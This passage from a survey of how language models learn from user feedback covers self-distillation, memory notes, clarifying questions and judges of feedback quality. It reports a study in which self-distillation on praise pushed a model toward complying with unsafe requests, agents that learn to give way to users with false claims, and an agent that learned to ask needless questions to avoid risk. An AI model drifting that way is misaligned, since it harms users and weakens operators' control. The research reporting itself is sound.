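| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

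The gains are small, except for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. But that model got worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. This makes sense, since the quality of the teacher depends on how well the model understands the complaint, but size can't be the whole explanation because Qwen3-4B also had by far the largest gain.

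Training on ordinary chats also helped a little. With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4. Imitating the logged replies worked much worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older models, and users had often complained about them.

A follow-up that has nothing to do with the answer usually has little effect on training. In one test, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked what 27 times 4 is. The advantages were close to zero throughout the email. Sometimes a change of topic slightly reinforced tokens the model had been unsure about, so moving on without commenting on an answer can count as weak approval.

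The method can also adapt to one person quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the untrained version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. A simulated user with fixed preferences is much more consistent than most people, so the model would probably take longer to learn what a real user likes.

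### When it would raise the user's hidden reward

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward, but this method has none. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, the method can still be interpreted as increasing a reward that the user never states.

1. The user tends to choose next messages that bring more reward: p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) e^{r(x, y, o)} / Z(x, y), where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
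2. The teacher uses the message as Bayes' rule prescribes: π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) p(o | x, y).

The second assumption implies that the advantage of a whole reply equals log p(o | x, y) − log p(o | x). The first implies that this difference equals r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y). Averaging over the messages the user might send gives r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), which is the hidden reward minus a normalising term.

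The paper calls these assumptions idealised. Another problem is that Z depends on the answer. If an answer makes the user equally unhappy whatever they type next, with a reward of −10 for every possible message, then log Z is also −10 and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for an answer worth +10 whatever they type. So the method raises the hidden reward only if Z is about the same for all the answers being compared, and it can't learn from displeasure that doesn't show in what people write.

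Self-distillation also struggles when a message shows that the model failed but not why. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) describes self-distillation getting worse in a setting with few successes, even though the teacher saw feedback on the failed attempt. The paper proposes having the teacher identify which decision caused the failure before the student learns from it.

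### How far a lesson should reach

Suppose a passenger asks the railway assistant to explain refunds in under 100 words and gets 300. She replies that this is far too long, that an example would help, and that she also needs the next train to York. The limit was part of her request, so the assistant should learn to respect such limits. The example would improve this explanation but not every explanation, and the question about York is unrelated to the first answer. Hindsight self-distillation gives the teacher her whole reply and makes one update from it.

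*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that gives each part of such a message its own scope. The model first splits the message into separate remarks. For each remark c, it considers V(x), the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request.

- If every answer in V(x) satisfies c, the remark is a Fix, like the word limit.
- If some answers in V(x) satisfy c and others don't, it is a Spec (a specific refinement), like the example.
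- If c gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, it is a Null, like the train to York.

The method then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The Generalist learns from Fixes by hindsight self-distillation. The teacher's prompt includes only the Fixes, and a KL penalty discourages other changes. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short note on what is missing. If it outputs APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once.

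On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary hindsight self-distillation reached 49.6. The full method also raised Ministral3-14B's score from 49.8 to 53.2. Training the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs instead gave Ministral a score of only 51.1, so separating them accounts for a good part of the gain. Removing the KEEP examples, which teach the option to leave an answer unchanged, lowered Ministral's IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because the Specialist kept revising answers that already met the instructions.

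Real feedback helped less than simulated feedback. After training on real conversations, Ministral gained about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its answers beat the logged ones only about one point more often. A separate model judged 50.4% of the real feedback fully usable, compared with 97.0% of the simulated feedback. For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the remarks in real feedback were Fixes, 42.9% Specs and 37.7% Nulls, so by this count fewer than one in five justified a change to the model's default behaviour.

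These scopes depend on the request rather than the person. The Specialist has access only to the current conversation, so it can't take into account that someone asked for a vegan version of a pasta recipe last month. The personas of Jin and colleagues cover that case, but they don't separate corrections that everyone needs from matters of taste. A model that serves many people needs scopes based on both the request and the person.

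### Learning from old conversations

Logged conversations are convenient, but another model often wrote the replies. Data is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained produced it, and off-policy otherwise. With off-policy data, a user may be complaining about a mistake that the current model would never make.

Suhr and Artzi could correct for the difference between the model that acted and the model being trained because they still had the old versions and could compute how probable each action had been. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the logs don't include those probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore computed the advantages on the logged replies as if their own model had written them, and accepted that the result was biased. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama, which made the data on-policy, but the users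 had been complaining about the original ones.

On-policy data also reduces forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the effect on their other abilities, including safety. Supervised fine-tuning clearly weakened those abilities, whereas reinforcement learning in most cases did as well or better on the new task with little loss elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning made little difference, and further tests suggested that the on-policy data was what reduced forgetting.

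Their explanation uses a toy model with two probability peaks, one for old skills and one for the new task. Imitating outside examples moves probability from the old peak to the new task, while training on the model's own answers mostly shifts the new peak and leaves the old one alone. In a compatible result, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task, and that on-policy reinforcement learning favoured the solutions that moved it least.

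The data doesn't have to be perfectly fresh. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that answers generated once by the starting model weren't enough, but having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. A short release cycle like Cursor's should therefore bring much of the benefit. However, a program could check the answers in their tasks, and users' reactions are noisier.

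### When the user is wrong

The passenger with no right to a refund praises the model when it falsely promises her one and argues when it refuses. The last column of the table shows how the methods differ in handling her feedback.

| Method | What it assumes about users | Does it need on-policy data? | What a mistaken passenger does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live yes/no rewards | They watch the agent, react quickly and usually judge correctly | It collects its own each round and reweights older data | Her praise rewards the false promise, unless other users outweigh it |
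| RESPECT | Their next words show whether they are satisfied | It collects its own each round | Her praise makes the promise a training example; the best version discards her complaint about a refusal |
| Rewrites and personas | Their follow-ups say what to improve, and their tastes persist | No, though persona-based rewards use freshly sampled answers | The rewrite promises a refund, and survives if the reward model likes it |
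| Hindsight self-distillation | Their messages contain information that the model can interpret | The exact form does; an approximate form uses logs | If the model gives way to her in conversation, it learns to give way beforehand |
| Fix, Spec and Null | Each remark can be judged against the original request | No, though a second round on fresh data helped | The model may label her claim a Fix, since it has no booking to check |

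Nobody looks up the booking in any of these methods. The reward model and the labelling model provide extra assessments, but they don't have access to the refund rules unless somebody supplies them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback, and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt.

Self-distillation can also make a model less safe when the user's feedback is correct. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3-14B on its own answers to 20 harmful requests. The model answered all 20 safely at the start, and simulated users, instructed to accept refusals and stay positive, praised it for this. Yet on a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, its compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 55% with on-policy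 training and as much as 64% with off-policy training.

This can happen because the formula for the advantage has no term for whether the user approved. It measures only how the user's message changes the probability of each token, and praise in the prompt may make a refusal slightly less probable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the praise shifts the first few tokens, which determine whether the model refuses, and that each round of training starts from the shifted model and shifts it further. Consistent with this explanation, compliance didn't rise in a control where the teacher's prompt contained "Do not help with my request" instead of praise.

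The experiment is harsher than normal use because it trains repeatedly on the same 20 requests, and the researchers report results from the point in training where scores were highest. But the effect grew with model size, up to the largest model they tested, which had 32 billion parameters. Training only on random harmless requests didn't cause the effect, but mixing such requests with the harmful ones didn't prevent it.

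## Learning through written memory and questions

A company can also keep the weights fixed and have the system store notes. After a correction, the system writes down what it should have done. When a similar request arrives, it finds the note and puts it in the model's context window. This changes the policy because the model now reads the note before it answers.

### One correction, step by step

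Suppose a passenger books two separate tickets, misses her connection at York and asks for a refund. The railway assistant promises her one. A clerk checks the booking and writes back that she had left only six minutes to change trains, and that the company refunds separate tickets only if the timetable allowed at least ten.

1. A language model decides whether the remark contains anything worth keeping. It would discard "thanks".
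2. The model turns the remark into a rule and leaves out the passenger's name: WHEN a passenger with separate tickets has missed a connection, THEN check that the timetable allowed ten minutes before promising a refund.
3. The software converts the rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. If an existing note is close enough, the model merges the two. Otherwise the software adds a new note.
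4. A month later, another passenger writes that he missed his train at Leeds and wants his money back. The software computes an embedding of his request and retrieves the nearest notes.
5. The model reads the rule along with the request. It asks for his booking reference, finds a seven-minute gap, and explains why he can't have a refund.

The filtering, merging and retrieval follow the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026). The WHEN–THEN form comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the second passenger never mentioned separate tickets, so the search could easily return a note about delayed trains instead.

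### Asking before acting

Liang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an agent that also asks the user a question when an instruction is ambiguous and its notes don't resolve it. It asks only one question, stores the answer, and then acts on its notes about that user. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it and the agent revises the notes. Each user's notes are separate, so one person's taste in drinks can't affect what the agent does for anyone else.

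They tested it on two jobs. A simulated robot fetched things and put them away for 40 users, and a shopping assistant chose among three products, or none, for 20 users. Language models played the users, although a fixed program judged the purchases. The test had four phases:

1. The agent started with no notes and learned each user's preferences from feedback.
2. It handled new requests without any feedback.
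3. The users' preferences changed, and the agent got the requests from the first phase again, with feedback. Someone who used to want herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink.
4. It handled new requests without feedback, under the changed preferences.

The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly in the second and fourth phases.

| Version of the agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
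|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the household agent that could only ask did worse than an agent with no memory. It had stopped asking because its old notes seemed to answer every question. The shopping agent that could only ask had the same trouble. It improved very little while practising under the changed preferences and made many more mistakes in that phase than the versions that took corrections, although its final score was higher than before the change.

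Once the agent could take corrections, asking questions added little to its final scores, at most 2.6 points in either job before the change and 0.5 points in the household job after it. Questions helped more at the start. The versions that asked did much better on their first attempts, whereas an agent that learns only from corrections has to make a mistake before it learns anything. That mistake hardly matters if the agent brings someone the wrong drink, but it matters a lot if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

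Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs corrections when preferences change. An agent that is certain of the user's preference asks no questions, and it sees the same requests and the same kitchen whether or not the user has switched from Coke to Sprite. It therefore can't detect the change and keeps making mistakes. With corrections, it makes at most one mistake per change, provided that each correction reveals the right action.

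### When a question is worth its cost

A question costs the person time and attention. Let p be the chance that the agent gets the task wrong without asking, q the chance that it gets it wrong after asking, L the cost of a mistake, and c the cost of the question. If the agent can use the stored answer n times, asking is worthwhile when

n (p − q) L > c.

Suppose a passenger asks an assistant for "the usual train home". The assistant has a 30% chance of picking the wrong one, and changing the ticket would take her ten minutes. Guessing would lose her three minutes on average, so it is well worth asking a question that settles the matter in ten seconds. Now suppose the assistant has no record of whether she likes a window seat. A guess will be wrong half the time, but she would mind the wrong seat only as much as losing five seconds. A ten-second question isn't worth asking for a single trip,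 but it is if she travels every week and the assistant saves her answer.

Each further question about the same task prevents fewer mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, an ideal question with m possible answers divides the chance of a mistake by at least m. For 200 ambiguous requests and questions with four possible answers, one question per request leaves at most 50 mistakes on average, and a second leaves at most 12.5. The second round interrupts people 200 more times to prevent fewer than 40 mistakes. The analysis assumes that people answer truthfully and that the agent always finds an ideal question, so real questions will do worse. Liang and colleagues limited their agent to one question per task to avoid burdening users, though they note that this made shopping tasks harder, since a product has several features to ask about.

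The rule's weak point is p, which the agent has to estimate. A stale note makes p look close to zero when it is actually high, as happened to the agents that could only ask. An assistant could date its notes and confirm an old one before doing anything high-stakes. Training can also cause the opposite problem, where the agent asks too many questions, as when Cursor's Composer learned to ask them to avoid risk.

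### Confirmation and correction

An agent that takes notes can learn from a person who only says whether the result was right, or from one who also explains what the agent should have done. Tablan and colleagues compared these two kinds of feedback on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench. In each task, the agent talks with a simulated customer, searches roughly 700 policy documents for the bank's rules, and updates a database. A program then checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

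The agent attempted every task four times, and finished a round of all 97 before starting the next. It worked under three conditions:

- Without memory, it could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- With confirmation, it learned after each attempt whether the result was right. After a success, it wrote down the action that had worked. After a failure, it could only write a warning about what it had done, because it didn't know the right answer.
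- With correction, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and turned it into a rule.

The agent wrote its notes only after the conversation ended, so that a confident mistake made halfway through couldn't become a rule. Tablan and colleagues ran all three conditions with Mistral Large but skipped confirmation with Claude Sonnet 5 to save money.

| Model and feedback | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
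|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, confirmation | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Corrections taught the agent much more than confirmation did. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with confirmation. Confirmation mostly helped it to repeat, very reliably, what it had already found by itself. It repeated its successes less reliably with corrections, probably because those tasks were harder and having the rule doesn't guarantee a second success.

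Nearly all of the improvement came on tasks the models had already attempted. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48. But first attempts were only about as good as without memory, when Mistral solved 6 tasks and Sonnet 22, even though by the end of the first round the store already held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. A railway's refund questions overlap more, so notes might carry over better there, but this experiment doesn't show that.

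The notes also helped models that hadn't collected them. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes, and Mistral rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's. Mistral reached only about 24% with its own notes, even on its fourth attempt.

These results are probably the best case for written memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system, they ran each condition once, and the feedback was never wrong. Few customers could supply a complete and correct list of actions, so it would have to come from someone like the railway's clerk or from a resolved support ticket. Confirmation is easier to get and can sometimes come from a measured outcome instead of a person.

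Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MemoryBench*, got less encouraging results with feedback closer to what users give. They had a language model play users who commented on answers to tasks from 11 datasets, then tested whether various systems did better on new tasks. None of the three specialised memory systems consistently beat a plain search through the old conversations. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, the model did best with no memory. On legal and academic tasks, scores rose and fell a good deal as feedback accumulated. Ai and colleagues think these systems store feedback as facts to look up, when most of it is about how to do a task. The WHEN–THEN rules may work better partly because they contain an instruction.

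### When the work changes

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave agents one kind of task after another without telling them when the kind changed. The model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed frozen, and the only feedback the agents received was whether they had succeeded. The researchers tested three methods. ReasoningBank writes a lesson after each task and later retrieves only the most similar one. GEPA keeps rewriting a block of instructions that the model reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the program code around the model.

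The table shows how many percentage points each method had gained by the end of each of the four task streams, averaged over all the tasks in the stream.

| Stream | What changes | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about three databases in turn | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Requests with details missing, then complete requests for the same tools | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
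| Domain | Science experiments, then software tools, then a database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound | Two databases, then both kinds of tool request | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

The gains are modest because the agents lost part of what they learned. Forgetting usually comes from changes to a model's weights, but these agents forgot even though their weights stayed fixed. On average, GEPA gained 6.2 points on the task it was practising and lost 4.3 on the other tasks. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 and lost 1.9.

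The workflow stream matters most for human grounding, because the agents had to learn when to ask. In its first half, requests lacked a detail that only the user could supply, while in the second half, requests were complete and an unnecessary question counted against the agent. Before any learning, the agent asked for missing details in about 4 to 6% of the incomplete requests and guessed in more than 90%. Practice on incomplete requests raised GEPA's rate of asking to 29.8%, and practice on complete ones then cut it to 11.2%. In the compound stream, which ends with the same two kinds of request, Meta-Harness learned to ask 60.8% of the time. A later edit replaced the rule about asking with instructions to act at once, and the rate fell to 8.5%.

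The agents should have learned to ask when a request was incomplete and otherwise to act. Each batch of feedback supported only one of these two rules, and the agents kept overwriting one with the other. ReasoningBank kept both rules in separate notes but didn't reliably retrieve the right one, because the two kinds of request used almost the same words and their embeddings were as similar across the two kinds as within each. By the end, 52% of the incomplete requests retrieved a lesson from the complete ones.

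### How notes go wrong

A note can be accurate but too general. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user called Kate asks for Coke, and the agent records it as her favourite drink. The next day she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The first note would have looked correct to anyone who read it. Tablan and colleagues may have seen the same problem. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral could solve without memory, it solved only 10 with corrections. Chance could explain the loss, but they suspect that rules are sometimes applied wrongly in situations that look alike.

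Rules also disappear when a system shortens its notes. In the compound stream, GEPA cut seven sections of database advice, totalling 3,386 characters, to a single section of 1,034, and by the end it had lost its earlier 4-point gain on one of the databases. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the facts in a model's context and silently dropped some constraints on its behaviour. A lost constraint is harder to notice than a lost fact. For example, if a summary leaves out the rule about asking for a booking reference before discussing someone's journey, conversations get quicker and passengers may well be pleased.

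Notes can also be false from the start. Liang and colleagues' system filters out remarks with no useful content, but it doesn't handle mistaken ones. If the passenger with no right to a refund insists that she has one, the system may save her claim. The error affects only her if each user has separate notes, but it could reach every passenger in a shared store like the one Tablan and colleagues used.

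### Text or weights

Lessons stored as text are easier to control than lessons stored in a model's weights. A manager who finds the false refund rule in the text can delete it. To remove it from the weights, she would have to retrain the model or restore an earlier version. Text also takes effect immediately and can be transferred to a new model.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In its example, a model can read a million tokens at once, uses half of them for a typical task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each task. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the remaining half in 50 days. The essay assumes that by then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on. The arithmetic is correct, but compression can lose useful information, as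 it did when GEPA lost its database rules.

Readability helps only if people read the notes, and in Tablan and colleagues' experiment nobody did. Even people who read them can see only what the system stored, not how the model will apply it, as the example of Kate's Coke shows.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks text can't be enough for open-ended learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) and the discussion below it, he imagines training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the textbooks' ideas or answer hard questions that go beyond them.

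His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, which in turn requires understanding other things, and there aren't enough layers to work through all of this in order. He thinks writing notes doesn't help, because the model starts the next pass with the same weights, so its own notes are as unintelligible to it as the textbook. A human student gets through the book because her brain changes as she reads.

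A commenter replied that writing gets around the limit, because the model can put into words what it works out in its last layers, and its first layers can read those words on the next pass. The commenter suggested that training could teach a model to write explanations that suit it especially well, but agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that such explanations are just more textbook material. Nobody had tested the idea experimentally.

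*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports some experimental evidence for changing a model's weights. Google researchers had a Llama model learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. When the model learned only from text in its context, it lost much of the first language as it learned the second. When the researchers added components whose weights changed as the model read, it kept nearly all of the first language.

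The banking tasks support Byrnes's argument a little. Even with the necessary documents already in the prompt, the best published models solved only about 40% of the tasks, so having the right text isn't always enough. But a bank's rules contain nothing as unfamiliar as eigenvectors, and Sonnet solved 48 of the 97 tasks on its last attempt with the help of short rules. Most of what users teach is similar. A refund condition, a new ticket name or a preference for tea combines ideas the model already has, so text can convey it. Byrnes's argument applies to learning a new field, and perhaps to skills like playing the saxophone, Patel's example.

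If a system later trained its weights on the notes that last, people could still read what the model was meant to learn, but deleting a note would no longer remove what the model had learned from it.

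## Deciding which interactions to learn from

A system needs a way to select which interactions to learn from, whether it keeps its lessons as notes or trains them into its weights. The selection could be made by the railway's clerk, by a rule that accepts every thumbs-up, or by the model itself. The selection can matter more than the training method.

### What an accepted failure does

The simplest way to train on lessons is to imitate them. Training raises the sum of log π(y | x) over the accepted interactions, so every accepted response becomes more likely in similar contexts. The sum doesn't depend on whether y was right, so accepted failures become more likely too.

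Even a fairly careful judge lets in a lot of failures when the model fails often. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the chance that the judge accepts a success, and b the chance that it accepts a failure. Then the share of failures among the lessons is

(1 − s) b / (s a + (1 − s) b).

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures, and the model learns from whatever the judge accepts. If the model succeeds half the time, about 8% of the examples it learns from are failures. If it succeeds one time in ten, 43% are. If learning from those failures then cuts its success rate to 1%, the share rises to 89%, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A model that is new to a job is therefore most at risk, because it fails often and has few good examples to outweigh the bad ones.

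### Up to a year of nightly training

Most experiments on learning from feedback measure only a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated up to a year of daily work with training at night.

The learner was Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. It worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it got 30 requests a day and had 15 steps for each to search, browse and buy something. A simulated user then reacted to the result. A judge picked the day's lessons, and overnight the software trained a small adapter on those and other recent lessons. A regular exam scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched 50 requests it never trained on. The model scored about 13 before any training.

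Kongsilp carried out 127 runs, most of them 14 days long, and compared four kinds of judge:

- **The true outcome.** The benchmark scores each purchase from 0 to 1, and an attempt becomes a lesson if it scores at least 0.5. For most real work, no such score exists.
- **The user's stated verdict.** A fixed rule accepts praise and ignores silence. It knows which kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, so it never misreads one.
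- **The learner itself.** The model reviews its own steps and purchase, then calls the attempt good or bad. In one version it also has the user's words.
- **A separate reader.** A second small model reads the request and the user's reaction, but has no information about what the learner did. Its weights stay frozen, so the learner's training can't change how it judges.

The table gives exam scores after two weeks. The separate reader's score comes from a later experiment with the same simulated user.

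| Judge | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Separate reader, first version | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Learner itself | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Learner itself, with the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| None (no learning) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first. After a week they averaged 55, or 45 with the user's words, while the models trained on true outcomes had reached 62. By day 14, all nine of the self-judging runs that lasted that long scored lower than they had a week earlier, a decline that a seven-day test would have missed.

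With the stated verdict, three runs reached 54 to 61 and the other two stayed at 14 to 19, about where they had started, so the average does not describe a typical run. This judge accepted at most seven lessons in a run, and none of them were failures.

Kongsilp let five models judge themselves with the user's words for a simulated year, but more time didn't help. Their scores peaked at about 52 in the first week, fell back to their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year, with three models at 0. One model trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Changing the adapter didn't prevent the decline either. Four designs, some of which froze older learning to protect it, all scored 46 to 53 after one week and 26 to 38 after two.

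### Polite reactions to failure

The simulated user in these runs was unrealistically plain. It said nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Kongsilp then replaced it with a user that had a personality and varied reactions, worded by another language model. When the agent bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, often with warm thanks.

Reading such a user is harder than finding feedback in a chat log, because the user's words can be positive even when the result is a failure. The first reader was trained mostly on Peng and colleagues' satisfaction labels, which include few cases like this. When someone wrote "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", it gave the top score.

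The second reader is a small model trained to reproduce labels from a much larger one, Qwen3-32B. The larger model labelled reactions from six public datasets and wrote several thousand difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite disappointment. On reactions held out from training, the reader misclassified only 2.9% of the negative ones as approval.

That wasn't good enough for the new user. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached with true outcomes, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of those three had learned from at least one and at most three interactions in which the shopper politely gave up. In one, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it and left. The reader scored this reaction 100, with 92% confidence.

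The training made such mistakes worse because it counted every step of an attempt as a separate example, and an attempt that bought nothing could take 15 steps, compared with three or four for a good purchase. Kongsilp tried counting each attempt once and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

The third reader first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, settling for something and silence. It gives a score only if the verdict is clear. On 589 recorded give-ups and polite complaints, it mistook 1.0% for approval, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

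Four of the five runs with this reader were at 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth had dropped to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. An untrained agent fails to buy anything in roughly 80% of its attempts, and half of the users it fails give up, so there are around 12 give-ups on the first day. At a 1% error rate, about one run in nine would learn from at least one of them, so the fifth run was not especially unlucky.

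Using a larger model to interpret users' reactions may not solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that produced the labels mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them.

### Clean lessons, but too few

Kongsilp extended these runs to 60 days. The four good ones fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, about as low as self-judging. The models trained on true outcomes still averaged 62.

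Failed attempts can't easily explain this fade, since they made up only 2 to 10% of what the four models learned from. But the models learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when using the true outcome, because clear approval was rare and the strict reader skipped most good attempts.

The cause is unknown. Some runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, but those runs lasted only 14 days. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone is the cause. Repetition might also contribute. Each night's training reuses the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day a lesson stays in use for about three weeks, compared with two or three days under the true-outcome judge.

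### When the customer can't see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp ran a harder test on τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark behind Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks. An agent serves airline and retail customers, played by Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmark checks the final state of a database that the customers never see. Two sizes of Qwen3 each practised for 30 days, with three runs for each judge.

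The third reader interpreted the customers correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it in French and said that was everything. The thanks were sincere because the customer didn't know that the flights were still booked.

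Approval could even be more common after failures than after successes. Before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones, which made it a useful sign of success. For the airline, it found approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. This may be partly because the correct action in some airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request, and few people thank an agent for saying no. The same applies to refusing the railway passenger who has no right to a refund.

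The table shows the percentage of exam tasks that the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) completed before and after the 30 days. The model never practised the telecom tasks.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Reader of reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

The judges differ most clearly in the airline column. Over all the tasks, the gap on day 30 was 13% against 4%, but three runs each are too few to establish that difference. The experiment had no untrained model for comparison over the month, so each fall is relative to the model's own first exam. The smaller model changed less, and its airline and retail scores with the reader stayed the same.

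In the true-outcome row, every lesson was correct, yet the model got worse at two of the three jobs. The retail drop is small enough to be noise. About three quarters of the lessons came from the airline job, where the model succeeded most often. A judge that accepts only successes will mostly accept examples of what the model can already do, and the model may forget the rest.

### How much the study can support

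In WebShop, the agent mainly learned to finish purchases, and the 12 runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of its exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99% of them. Its purchases matched the requests about as well as before, scoring 67 out of 100 at the start and 63 at the end. This helps explain how a handful of lessons could raise a run's score to 60, and how learning from one task where the agent gave up could ruin the run by teaching it not to buy. In a job that needs subtler skills, a single lesson would probably help or harm less.

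Kongsilp pooled 97 of the 14-day runs and compared the share of failures among a run's lessons with its final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the true-outcome runs, it was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, as the formula for s, a and b shows. Once an agent has collapsed, nearly all its attempts fail, so its later lessons will be failures too. Among the runs in which the agent judged its own attempts, failures made up 17 to 47% of the lessons, and their share was only weakly related to the final score.

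The first night gives better evidence, because every run starts from about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest reached at least 28.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop ones. The third reader's labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the give-up that the second reader had misread, so that reader's success with the same simulated user is not an independent test. The learner also got a second try after a bad attempt under every judge except the true outcome, and the training used the successful retries, which may explain some of the gap. Most conditions had only three to five runs, so the exact averages matter less than the recurring rise and fall under self-judging.

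### A larger model judging itself

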